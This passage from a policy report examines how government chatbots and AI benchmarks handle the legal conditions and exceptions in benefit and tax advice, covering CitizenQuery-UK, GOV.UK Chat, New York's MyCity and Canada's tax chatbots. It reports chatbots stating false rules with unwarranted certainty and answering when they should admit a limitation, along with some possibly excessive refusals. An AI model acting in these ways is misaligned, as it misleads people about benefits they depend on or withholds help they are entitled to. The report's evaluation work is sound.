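Checking several sources may not help. Osofsky reports that the IRS's simplifications also appear in tax software, reference works and training materials for accountants. An assistant could find the same simplified rule in five places and treat the agreement as confirmation, even though all five copied it from one publication. A model may also have learned the simplified version in pretraining because it is more common than the regulation.

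Retrieving the regulation itself would supply the missing conditions, but it may not show how officials apply them. During the pandemic, many permanent residents were stuck abroad for more than a year. A border official told a reporter that officers took cancelled flights into account when deciding whether to readmit people. Someone who read only the formal rule on long absences might not have tried to return. A good answer may need both the regulation and the guidance on applying it.

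A tester could find out whether a condition is missing because of the guidance page or the model by having the same model answer from the page and then from the regulation. If the condition is missing only from the answer based on the page, the page is the likely cause. If it is missing from both answers, the model left it out.

### Summaries that overgeneralise

Models can also drop qualifications that their sources contain. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the models' summaries had nearly five times the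 odds of containing a broad generalization.

The equivalent in a benefits answer would be turning "students who work at least 20 hours a week may qualify" into "working students qualify". However, a scientific paper's limits are often implied by its methods or choice of participants, while a regulation usually states its exceptions outright, which may make them harder to miss. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, although the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones. The study compared finished models, so it can't show how much preference tuning contributed.

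If models do generalize legal guidance in this way, the losses will compound. Suppose a guidance page keeps 80% of the legal conditions that matter to applicants, and a model keeps 80% of those in its answer. The applicant then sees only 64% of the conditions that matter. A test that compares the answer with the page would find the second loss but not the first.

### Would anyone read the whole rule?

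Agencies can reasonably defend simplification on the grounds that a complete rule doesn't help people who don't read it. Officials had some evidence that people don't. In usability tests, people read an answer and then asked a question it had already answered.

The defence depends on how many people would read a complete answer, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a complete answer states ten conditions in plain words and its readers remember five, about the same proportion as in the experiments on contracts. A short answer that states only two conditions can convey at most two, so the complete answer conveys more on average if over 40% of people read it. The officials believed that most people would not read it, but they gave no figures. The share probably depends on how long the answer is and how much the person needs the benefit.

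The average also doesn't show whether each person learns about the condition that decides their own case, which is what matters most to them. Remembering five other conditions doesn't help a student with a full meal plan. The complete SNAP answer covers meal plans in one short sentence, so leaving it out saves very little reading.

Layered answers, which give a short reply first and put the details behind a link, might help. Emma already worked this way, and its reply about travel shows how layering can fail. To find the warning about citizenship, the permanent resident had to click a link about "physical presence", get a second reply that did not contain the warning, and then read the web page that opened underneath. The page that opened with the first reply also led to the warning, but only inside a tab about trips lasting *longer than a year*, which someone planning to be away for eight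 months had no reason to open.

Adding one 17-word sentence to the first reply would have solved this: "If you plan to apply for citizenship, a trip of more than six months can delay it." The people affected would then know why they should read on. The details of how to prove continuous residence could stay behind the link.

For tax guidance, Osofsky similarly suggests that the IRS flag its own simplifications and that an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office review the flags. In *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, Blank and Osofsky (2021) consider adding warnings and references to the formal law. A general warning that "other rules may apply" would have done little to help the permanent resident, who needed to know that the length of the trip mattered and what it could affect. Blank and Osofsky did not interview users, so their study can't show how many people followed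 Emma's links or would have noticed a clearer warning.

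## How the accuracy of answers to citizens is measured

A test that checks only for false sentences would have passed Emma's reply about the eight-month trip. Many automatic tests work this way because software can then score thousands of answers without a lawyer. Whether a test can detect a missing exception depends on what it compares the answer with and what it counts.

### How CitizenQuery-UK works

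In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) introduced CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about British government services. They copied 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the government's main website. A language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, then wrote questions that a particular kind of person, such as a nurse in England, might ask, and answered each question using only the page it was based on.

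The researchers instructed Qwen to use simple language and to ask about definite information, with no "may", "might", "possibly" or "could". After three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, the researchers adjusted the instructions to make the answers "digestible" and to prevent needless referrals to other authorities.

Assistants are scored against these reference answers, each of which is a model's simplification of guidance that may already simplify the law. If either step drops a legal condition, an assistant that omits it loses no points, and one that mentions it scores lower for adding an unsupported claim. The references can also contain plain mistakes. One in the paper tells an employer that a refund usually takes three weeks but can take "up to 10 days" with bank details.

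Answers in the digestible style can still include exceptions. One sample answer the researchers gave Qwen says that people can't drive on public roads until they are 17, with exceptions for some disabled people.

Majithia and colleagues considered checking answers against the full GOV.UK pages and decided against it, because the pages contain many conditional statements for different readers and only a sophisticated judge could work out which ones applied to the question. But working that out is the hardest part of an eligibility question, and in their study Qwen did it once, when it wrote the reference.

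The scoring has three steps:

1. A small classifier looks for abstention, which means declining to answer. An answer with a disclaimer still counts as an answer.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, splits the answer into single claims. It has already split the reference into single facts.
3. The same model checks whether the reference supports each claim.

If the reference has K facts and the answer makes N claims, of which the reference supports S, the scores are:

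precision = S / N

recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

verbosity = N − K

If the reference has 10 facts and the answer makes 16 claims, 8 of them supported, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.8, F1@K is about 0.62 and verbosity is +6.

### Results for eleven models

The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 questions and four OpenAI models on 500. They told the models to be concise and gave them details such as the person's age group, region and income level. The models had no retrieval and answered from memory. These are the results without sample answers in the prompt:

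| Model | Abstained | Mean F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Average verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | +16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | +5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.22% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | +11.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.37% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | +5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | +6.7 |
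| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | +6.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.40% | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | +8.5 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.60% | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | +7.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | +14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.20% | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | +14.0 |

Llama 3.1 8B also served as the judge, so its own score may be too high.

The models answered almost every question. The classifier mistakes about 1 in 150 proper answers for an abstention, so only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly above the classifier's error rate. The low rates fit the suspicion that preference tuning teaches models to answer whether or not they know the answer, but a model that knew GOV.UK well would also have no reason to decline, because Qwen wrote every question from a page that answers it. The low rates are a problem only because some of the answers were bad.

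Most answers scored well, but a minority pulled the averages down. ChatGPT 5.2's figures are roughly what you would get if 15% of its answers scored zero and the rest about 0.95, yet it abstained on only 0.2% of the questions. Some low-scoring answers may be correct but contain facts that the reference leaves out.

Other answers were wrong, and the Open Data Institute, the British non-profit that led the work, published several examples. In one, Llama 3.1 8B answered that a court order was essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. The official guidance, *How to apply for a birth re-registration to add the father's details*, lists other routes for unmarried parents. For example, both parents can attend the register office, or one can bring a declaration that the other has completed. In another, Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax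 deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. Like the café worker's question about SNAP, the charity's question left out a fact that the answer depended on.

All eleven models made more claims than the reference, by between 5 and 17 on average. If they had learned to give short, confident answers, as suspected, they should have made fewer. Reward models that score long answers higher could have caused the extra claims, but the test covers only finished models, so it can't show what preference tuning contributed.

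Majithia and colleagues treat negative verbosity as a sign of omission. This measure can miss omissions in long answers, because an answer with ten extra claims may still lack a condition that matters. The researchers found that the longest answers, such as those from Claude 4.5 Haiku, contained tables and repeated or loosely related information.

The researchers also ran the test with three sample answers in the prompt. Six models then wrote less, and five of those six scored lower, each by less than 0.05. The Open Data Institute concludes that models become less accurate when they have to be concise, but the scoring formula could account for part of the drop. For example, a long answer might make 20 claims with 15 supported, and a short one 12 claims with 9 supported. Both have a precision of 0.75, but if the reference has 10 facts, the long answer scores 0.86 and the short one 0.82.

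### How a perfect score can hide a missing exception

The recall formula counts supported claims, but it should count the facts those claims cover. Here is an invented reference for the SNAP student question, with claims from an invented answer.

| Fact in the reference | Claims in the answer |
|---|---|
| Students enrolled at least half-time need an exemption | "Full-time students need an exemption." "Half-time students need one too." |
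| Paid work for 20 hours a week is an exemption | "Working 20 hours a week exempts you." "The work has to be paid." |
| The household's income must be within a limit | "There is an income limit." "It applies to your household." |
| Students apply through their state's SNAP office | "You have to apply." "Your state's SNAP office takes applications." |
| A meal plan that provides most meals rules a student out | None |

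The reference supports all eight claims, so precision is 8/8, or 1. Recall is min(8/5, 1), which is also 1. The answer gets a perfect F1@K, even though it would lead a student with a full meal plan to believe they could qualify.

The published results suggest that surplus claims have a large effect on real scores too. Even with perfect recall, an answer with Claude 4.5 Haiku's median score of 0.92 needs a precision of at least 0.86. If the reference had ten facts and the answer had the model's average surplus of about 17 claims, the answer would make about 27 claims, and the judge would have marked about 23 of them as supported. Either the answer states the same facts in several ways, or the judge approves claims that the reference doesn't contain. The researchers' manual checks found little overlap between claims and little disagreement with the judge, so the surplus remains unexplained.

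F1@K comes from tests of open-ended writing, such as an essay on a broad topic, where nobody can list every fact that a good answer should include. Testers instead choose K, the number of correct claims they want. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, object that the method can't identify which facts are missing. CitizenQuery-UK doesn't need this workaround, because it already has a list of facts for every question. *LongRecall* (2025) defines recall as the share of the listed facts that an answer covers:

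recall = reference facts covered / K

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) also counts unique reference claims when it calculates F1@K. This correction lowers the SNAP answer's recall to 0.8 (4/5) and its F1@K to 0.89.

A recall of 0.8 doesn't measure how serious the omission is, because the answer would get the same score if it included the meal-plan rule and left out where to apply. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) weight each fact by its importance. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how relevant the fact is to the question and how central it is to the topic, and recall is then the share of the total weight that the answer covers.

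Weighting facts by how central people consider them could make recall more misleading for eligibility rules. Few people would call meal plans central to food assistance. If the four common facts each had a weight of 1 and the meal-plan rule had 0.25, the recall of an answer that omitted the rule would rise from 0.8 to 4/4.25, or 0.94. An exception often matters a great deal to a few people and not at all to everyone else, so its weight should depend on who is asking.

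*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that lists of separate facts also can't represent how the facts are ordered and grouped. An answer might mention both the meal-plan rule and the 20-hour exemption but wrongly say that working 20 hours overrides the meal-plan rule. A checker looking for each fact separately could still mark both as covered.

### German and Dutch public-sector tests

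In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for German public administration. The part closest to eligibility advice has 129 questions about three laws, taken from ministries' FAQ pages. The models received the full text of the law and had to answer in language the public could understand, using at most five sentences, half the length of the complete SNAP answer.

This test partly measures completeness. One of its four metrics splits the answer and the ministry's reply into claims and checks whether each text contains the other's claims, so an answer loses points for omitting something the ministry included. But the test has no separate score for exceptions, and it averages this metric with the other three.

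The choice of reference can also penalize a complete answer. Suppose a model's answer includes an exception from the law that the ministry's simplified reply leaves out. The first metric would treat the exception as unsupported. A second, meant to catch errors caused by irrelevant text, could count it as an error the model picked up from the law. A third, which compares the answer with the law itself, would credit it.

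The models did worse on these questions than on the two sets with short source texts. Qwen3 4B, a small model, ranked first on questions about short administrative passages but twentieth on questions about the laws, and the share of its claims supported by the source fell from 88% to 63%. Retrieving the whole law may therefore not be enough for a small model to answer accurately. The FAQ answers are also less reliable as references, because nobody had checked that each one follows from the legal text.

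In *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) compared 31 models for the City of Amsterdam. They measured factual accuracy with translated multiple-choice exams, which can't test whether a written answer is complete. They measured honesty with 530 prompts that language models had drafted and people had checked and corrected. A good model should respond to each prompt by admitting a limitation, for example because the question rests on a false premise or doesn't give enough information.

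GPT-5 had the highest factual score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score. It disclosed the limitation in only 14% of cases, compared with 43% for the older GPT-4o. These results are better evidence that models answer when they shouldn't than CitizenQuery-UK's abstention rates are, because here answering is the mistake. An assistant that did the same would tell the café worker "Yes" without asking about income or a meal plan.

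Samson and colleagues suggest that recent training may reward answers that seem helpful, and so favour confidence over doubt. They didn't compare any model before and after preference tuning, so this is a guess. They also turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, which may have affected newer models more. Across all the models, those with higher factual scores tended to be slightly more honest.

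Neither test measures whether an answer includes the exceptions that matter to the person asking. The models tested in both are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

### What to count in eligibility advice

A suitable measure would start from the law. For each question, benefits lawyers would list the provisions that could change the result for that person, given what they have said. The completeness label in LegalRewardBench comes close, but a model assigned it. Graders would then count four things:

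- how many of the listed provisions the answer states correctly and connects to the right rule
- how many claims the law contradicts or doesn't support
- whether the verdict is more certain, or less certain, than the known facts justify
- how many of the missing facts the answer asks for or makes its verdict depend on

The short SNAP answer would do badly on all four. Graders would also need to count the provisions in an answer that can't affect the person, because otherwise an assistant could score well by reciting the whole regulation.

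Testers should report the share of answers that omit at least one listed provision, because average coverage can be high even when many answers are incomplete. If each of 100 answers should state five provisions and half of the answers omit one, average coverage is 90%, but 50 answers could mislead the people who receive them.

Testers could also ask pairs of questions that differ in a single fact, such as whether the same café worker has a full meal plan. If the assistant answers "Yes" both times, it has missed the exception, and software can detect that without judging the rest of the answer. But these pairs wouldn't test whether the assistant would mention meal plans to a student who hadn't brought them up, so graders would still have to read the answers to ordinary questions.

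Such a test would cost more than CitizenQuery-UK because lawyers would have to write the lists and keep them current. SNAP's income limits, for example, change every October. A few hundred questions on the most common benefits would be cheaper to maintain than 22,066, and would reveal more about missing exceptions.

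## Errors found in government chatbots

Reporters, tax specialists and auditors have tested government chatbots by asking them ordinary questions and checking the answers against the law. They used far fewer questions than the benchmarks, so their error rates are rough. But they tested complete services, including the search, the standing instructions and the warnings on the page, and they published some of the wrong answers. Most of those answers contain at least one of the errors in the short SNAP answer: a dropped condition, a dropped exception, unwarranted certainty or an added claim. The causes are harder to establish because people outside an agency usually see only the question and the reply, not the passages the search retrieved for the model.

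### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised information from more than 2,000 of its business web pages. The non-profit newsroom The Markup tested the chatbot and reported in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published in March 2024, that the answers were often incomplete and at worst "dangerously inaccurate".

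One test concerned rental assistance, such as vouchers that help low-income tenants pay rent. Quartz quotes the chatbot's reply: "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." But the city has banned landlords from discriminating against these tenants since 2008, with some exceptions, and its website explains the ban. Ten members of The Markup's staff asked the chatbot about vouchers, and all got the same wrong answer.

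The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot also answered that employers could take their workers' tips and that businesses could refuse cash, both of which are illegal in New York. These replies are added claims stated with unwarranted certainty. The chatbot got the basic rules wrong, which is a more serious error than missing exceptions.

The voucher error probably didn't come from the source text, since the city's website has the right rule. The search may have missed the page, or the model may have misread it. Federal law generally lets landlords refuse vouchers and businesses refuse cash unless a state or city forbids it, so if the search failed, the model could easily have answered from its training data with the rule that applies in much of the country. That explanation doesn't fit the answer about tips, because federal law also stops employers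 from keeping them. Preference tuning might have made the model more likely to answer when the search had found nothing useful, but the published tests can't show whether that happened.

Ten identical answers suggest a stable fault, but other answers changed between attempts. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot firmly answered "no". The Markup then asked the same question twice in the same words and got two very different replies, one of which included a disclaimer that the chatbot was not a lawyer. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system while they tested it.

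The chatbot's page originally warned of occasional "incorrect, harmful or biased content". After the investigation, the city labelled the chatbot a beta product and told visitors to check its answers and not to use them as legal or professional advice. The new warning apparently didn't carry over to the chatbot's answers. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it still answered yes.

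Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online while admitting that its answers were "wrong in some areas". A city spokesperson told Engadget that the chatbot had given thousands of people timely, accurate answers, but the statement included no accuracy rate. The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would take.

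New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani called the city's AI chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026. Mamdani was looking for savings and cited no new tests, so the closure isn't evidence of how accurate the chatbot was by then.

### How GOV.UK Chat produces an answer

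GOV.UK Chat is a more recent and more carefully tested system. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in 2023 and used an OpenAI model for its first experiment. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude models. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it handles a question:

1. A model classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer.
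2. A search finds passages with a similar meaning to the question, and ranks current and authoritative kinds of page higher.
3. Claude writes an answer, under instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK's style.
4. A separate check blocks answers that break the service's content rules.

The chatbot can also ask a clarifying question if the user's question is ambiguous. If GOV.UK does not contain a complete answer, the chatbot gives a "partial" one that points to the most relevant guidance. Some incomplete answers are therefore intentional, and they do little harm if they tell the reader what is missing.

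The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools graded the answers, and counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content.

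This is a fairly strict standard, and GDS says inaccurate answers often dealt with "some but not all aspects" of a question. This suggests many of the remaining errors are omissions, though GDS doesn't give a breakdown. The consequences depend on what is missing. Someone who asks how to apply for childcare support and when it starts will notice if the reply leaves out the start date, but has no reason to ask again if it leaves out an income limit.

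The 90% accuracy figure excludes questions that the chatbot doesn't answer. GDS reports that the chatbot answers 88% of questions within its scope. If both figures apply to the same questions, the chatbot answers about 79% of them accurately and 9% inaccurately, and leaves 12% unanswered.

The improvement from 76% to 90% cut the error rate by more than half. GDS credits its data scientists and better underlying models. It also reworked the search, the instructions and the handling of ambiguous questions, so the overall figures can't show how much each change contributed. The improvement does show that developers can remove many errors without abandoning preference-tuned models, since OpenAI and Anthropic both use preference tuning.

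Users' preferences can also affect accuracy through the choice of model. Satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies, but the most powerful recent models were slower. GDS chose accuracy and accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds. An agency that put satisfaction first might have chosen a faster, weaker model, which could have made its answers less accurate without any further training.

GDS reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between a soft launch in March and the official launch, and that performance matched the recent pilot.

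### Outside tests of GOV.UK Chat

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British body that helps people on low incomes with tax, asked GOV.UK Chat common tax questions in May 2026. It published three of the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The consumer organisation Which? ran its own tests with questions its readers often ask. The table sorts the main results by type of error.

| Tester | Question | Reply | Error |
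|---|---|---|---|
| Low Incomes Tax Reform Group | Does £5,000 of bank interest require a tax return? | It is below the £10,000 savings threshold, but other factors might require a return | None |
| Low Incomes Tax Reform Group | Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | Dropped condition, unwarranted certainty |
| Low Incomes Tax Reform Group | Must someone with a £33,000 pension repay the winter fuel payment? | No, followed later by advice to check the income threshold | Unwarranted certainty |
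| Which? | How does tax on rental income work? | The tax, a £1,000 allowance, reporting limits and a deadline | Dropped conditions |
| Which? | How can someone reduce inheritance tax? | A refusal, on repeated attempts | None of the four |

The answer about the house is the most serious error. British tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value, so someone who gives away a house that has risen in value may owe tax on the gain despite receiving no money. Some gifts of houses are exempt, for example when the house has always been the giver's only home. The answer "no" is therefore right for some people, but the question didn't include enough detail to tell whether the person was one of them.

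The chatbot may get some tax questions wrong partly because it lacks the relevant sources. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), which restated the same tests in July, adds that the chatbot does not draw on the manuals in which HMRC, the British tax authority, explains in detail how it interprets the law. But the rule about gifts is so basic that the missing manuals probably don't explain this error. The chatbot's search may have failed to find the rule, or the model may have found it and not used it.

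### The "No" about the winter fuel payment

The winter fuel payment helps older people with heating costs, and those with a total taxable income over £35,000 have to pay it back. The group's question mentioned only a £33,000 pension. If the person also had £2,500 in taxable interest, their income would be £35,500 and they would have to repay. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." It later suggested checking whether their income was over the threshold and linked to the right guidance.

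The reply did mention the income threshold, but only after giving an answer that depended on it. A test that splits an answer into separate facts could still give the reply full credit for mentioning the threshold. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group worries that people will read only the first line. An opening such as "No, unless your total taxable income is over £35,000" would have been almost as direct.

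Of all the published errors, this one looks most like what critics expect from preference tuning, because it gives a confident, pleasing verdict before mentioning the uncertainty. But the question also left out a fact, and its form invited a yes or no. The instruction to write in GOV.UK's style might have encouraged a direct opening too. Political expectations also favoured direct answers. In the government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the technology secretary argued that nobody should have to search hundreds of pages "to get a straight answer".

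GOV.UK Chat answered the bank interest question well, presumably with the same model and instructions, even though it was also a yes-or-no question with missing facts. If preference tuning pushes Claude towards unconditional answers, the effect is not strong enough to produce one every time. The passages may account for the difference, for example if the savings guidance lists other reasons for filing a return next to the £10,000 threshold.

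GDS could test part of this itself by asking the winter fuel question again with the same passages but a different instruction about how to begin the answer. If the unconditional "No" disappeared, the instruction would be a likely cause. Testing the effect of preference tuning directly would require a version of Claude from before that tuning, which Anthropic does not release.

### Correct answers with missing conditions

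Which? considered the answer on rental income technically correct. But the answer did not explain that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, or that they can't simply deduct mortgage interest. It also omitted Making Tax Digital, a reporting system that became compulsory in April 2026 for landlords and self-employed people earning more than £50,000.

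When the tester then asked about Making Tax Digital, the chatbot gave a detailed reply with the thresholds and dates. The guidance therefore contained the rule, and the search could find it. Either the search didn't return that passage for the broader question, or the model received the passage and left it out. A landlord who has never heard of Making Tax Digital wouldn't know to ask about it.

The refusals on inheritance tax show the opposite problem. Which? asked how to reduce the tax on an estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". According to a later message, the response didn't meet the service's content guidelines, which suggests that the check on finished answers blocked it. GDS designed the chatbot not to give advice, which probably caused these refusals. They show that an agency can make a preference-tuned model decline to answer, though this one may have declined too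 often.

One other disputed answer comes from tests by the tax expert Dan Neidle, which *The Times* reported at the launch, according to Horton (2026) in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*. According to Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, the question was what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level.

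The scheme excludes people who expect an adjusted net income (taxable income after certain deductions) above £100,000. Someone with exactly £100,000 is still eligible, so the verdict could be right. But the reported reply didn't mention the limit, and a small amount of other income could take the person over it. National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that the responsible government department disputes Neidle's criticism and considers the replies appropriate. A grader might agree with the department after checking only the verdict, but would agree with Neidle if the grading covered every condition that could change the result.

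The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but it gave no percentage and stressed that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The two results could both be correct, because the chatbot could average 90% across all topics by doing better on simple questions about driving licences and worse on tax.

### Canada's tax agents

In *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested the tax agency's phone agents and its chatbot. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls asking general questions about tax and benefits. They also checked recordings of real calls, some of which included general questions. The auditors graded accuracy and completeness separately.

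| Subject | Test calls, accurate | Test calls, complete | Real general questions, accurate | Real general questions, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 38% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 80% |

On the test calls about benefits and business taxes, at least two in five of the accurate answers were incomplete. So people leave things out too, even though they have had no preference tuning and can ask the caller for more details.

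The agents did better on real calls, possibly because the auditors' questions were harder than usual. But the estimates from real calls are rough. The auditors reviewed 51 recordings in each subject, and only about a fifth of the agency's calls are general questions, so each percentage in the last two columns is probably based on about ten calls.

The agency's scoring of its agents resembled a badly chosen reward. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping calls short and sticking to the schedule made up 45%, and communication 11.25%. The agency's own evaluators also missed omissions. In a sample of business calls that the evaluators had rated accurate and complete, the auditors judged 90% of them accurate but only 50% complete.

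The audit shows that trained evaluators can miss omissions even when they are listening for them. It doesn't show that the scoring caused the errors, since poor training or weak reference material could also have caused them.

### Charlie and the generative chatbot that followed

The auditors also asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, and other publicly available AI tools six tax questions, two on each subject. Charlie answered two correctly, and the other tools answered five. The auditors noted that Charlie's replies were brief and gave little context.

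At the time, Charlie answered from scripts that staff had prepared, much as Emma did, according to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025). It was not a large language model, so preference tuning can't have caused its errors. The scripts may have been wrong or too short, or Charlie may have matched questions to the wrong scripts.

The public tools scored better, which suggests that a general chatbot can beat a narrow official one despite being preference-tuned. But six questions are too few to be sure. A tool with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would get at least five right about 11% of the time, and two or fewer right about a third of the time.

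The agency was already testing a generative chatbot when the audit came out. In September 2025, the Canada Revenue Agency (2025) announced that this beta version would cover more topics by early November. Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reports that the beta chatbot was right about 90% of the time in tests before release. The agency said it would have to review every transcript to determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

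Experts could estimate a chatbot's accuracy without grading every answer. If accuracy was near 90%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would give an estimate within about 2 percentage points. The volume of questions makes this worthwhile. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026), people asked its chatbot more than 657,000 tax questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. At 90% accuracy, about 66,000 of the answers would have been wrong.

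In the only outside test of the generative version, the tax expert Joseph Devaney held nine conversations with it and found one plainly wrong answer, according to a summary in AllMind's *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?*. Because the sample is so small, this result is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 50%. Devaney also found that the chatbot struggled with vague questions, such as those about the reporting rules for bare trusts, in which one person holds property on behalf of another.

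Chatbots may make errors partly because users' questions leave out necessary facts. *CRA's online chat services* tells people to ask "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?" This advice helps people who already know that deadlines vary by type of taxpayer, but others need the chatbot to ask which type they are.

### A Canadian trial that counted fully correct answers

The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), another part of the Canadian government, has published more detailed results for a separate assistant called AI Answers. The assistant uses GPT-4.1, searches government websites and writes short replies in plain language. People asked it 7,851 questions in three public trials, and experts graded a sample of the answers.

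Accuracy was 94% in the first trial, 95% in the second and 96.7% in the third. The office also counted "golden" answers, which were fully correct and useful, and these rose from 66% in the first trial to 80.5% in the second. About one answer in seven in the second trial therefore counted as accurate but not golden. Not all of these answers left out conditions. In the third trial, the most common criticism was that a link led to a general topic page when the user needed a more specific one.

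Departments that reviewed answers from the trials also found outdated instructions and gaps in the source text on their own websites, and one reported that unclear pages led to confusing replies.

The designers found missing facts harder to deal with than they had expected. When the assistant asked a clarifying question, some users didn't answer, apparently because they hadn't scrolled down to see it. The office added an indicator that there was more text below. People may stop reading before they reach a clarifying question at the end of a long reply, just as they may miss the income condition in the winter fuel answer.

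### What to compare an assistant with

Officials often defend chatbots by comparing them with staff. Before the British launch, the minister Ian Murray told *The Times* that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context", as Public Sector Network reports. The chatbot's 90% and the Canadian staff's 17% are not directly comparable, although the gap makes his claim sound plausible. The figures come from different countries, questions and graders. The 17% covers difficult questions on one subject, while the 90% averages over everything people asked in a pilot.

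Even comparisons within a single audit can mislead. CJME quotes the Canadian Auditor General, Karen Hogan, as saying that Charlie's 33% was a little better than asking an agent about personal taxes. But Charlie's score covered all three subjects equally, while the agents' 17% covered only personal taxes. The agents averaged about 42% across the three subjects, higher than Charlie.

A fair comparison also depends on whether people can reach an agent. In 2024–25, callers who chose to speak to one waited an average of 31 minutes, and the agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering an agent. For many of those people, the alternative to a chatbot was reading the website or giving up. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time might be a clear improvement for them, even if a good agent would do better.

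However, about 80% of the calls agents answered were about the caller's own account, and the Canadian chatbot can't answer those questions itself. Agents were accurate on 93% of account questions about individual taxes and 98% of those about benefits. Replacing agents because of their poor results on general questions would remove the people who handle most calls fairly well.

These comparisons with staff cannot settle whether preference tuning reduces legal accuracy. An assistant could easily outperform agents who are right 17% of the time and still omit more conditions than it would have without the tuning. The comparisons address whether an agency should offer the assistant at all.

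The Canadian auditors came close to a good test of that second question, but they asked the chatbots only six questions, while they made 167 calls to agents with general questions. They could put every question from those calls to the generative chatbot, and to people who had only the official web pages, then grade all the answers for accuracy and completeness by the same standard. The agency would then know whether the chatbot, an agent or the website was most likely to give someone the condition that decides their case.

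## How citizens and caseworkers use the answers

An incomplete answer does harm only if someone relies on it. A student who reads "Yes, you can get SNAP" and then looks up the rules loses a few minutes, but a student who believes a "No" may never apply. Several recent studies measured how willing people are to rely on chatbots' answers and how often they check them. Only one used questions about benefits, and its participants were caseworkers.

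### Legal advice from a chatbot and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, had people in Britain rate advice on 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, modelled on questions posted online. Each problem had two answers, one from a lawyer and one from ChatGPT-4o. Each participant read nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on them. Half of the participants in the first experiment, and none in the second, knew who had written each answer.

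| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.55 |
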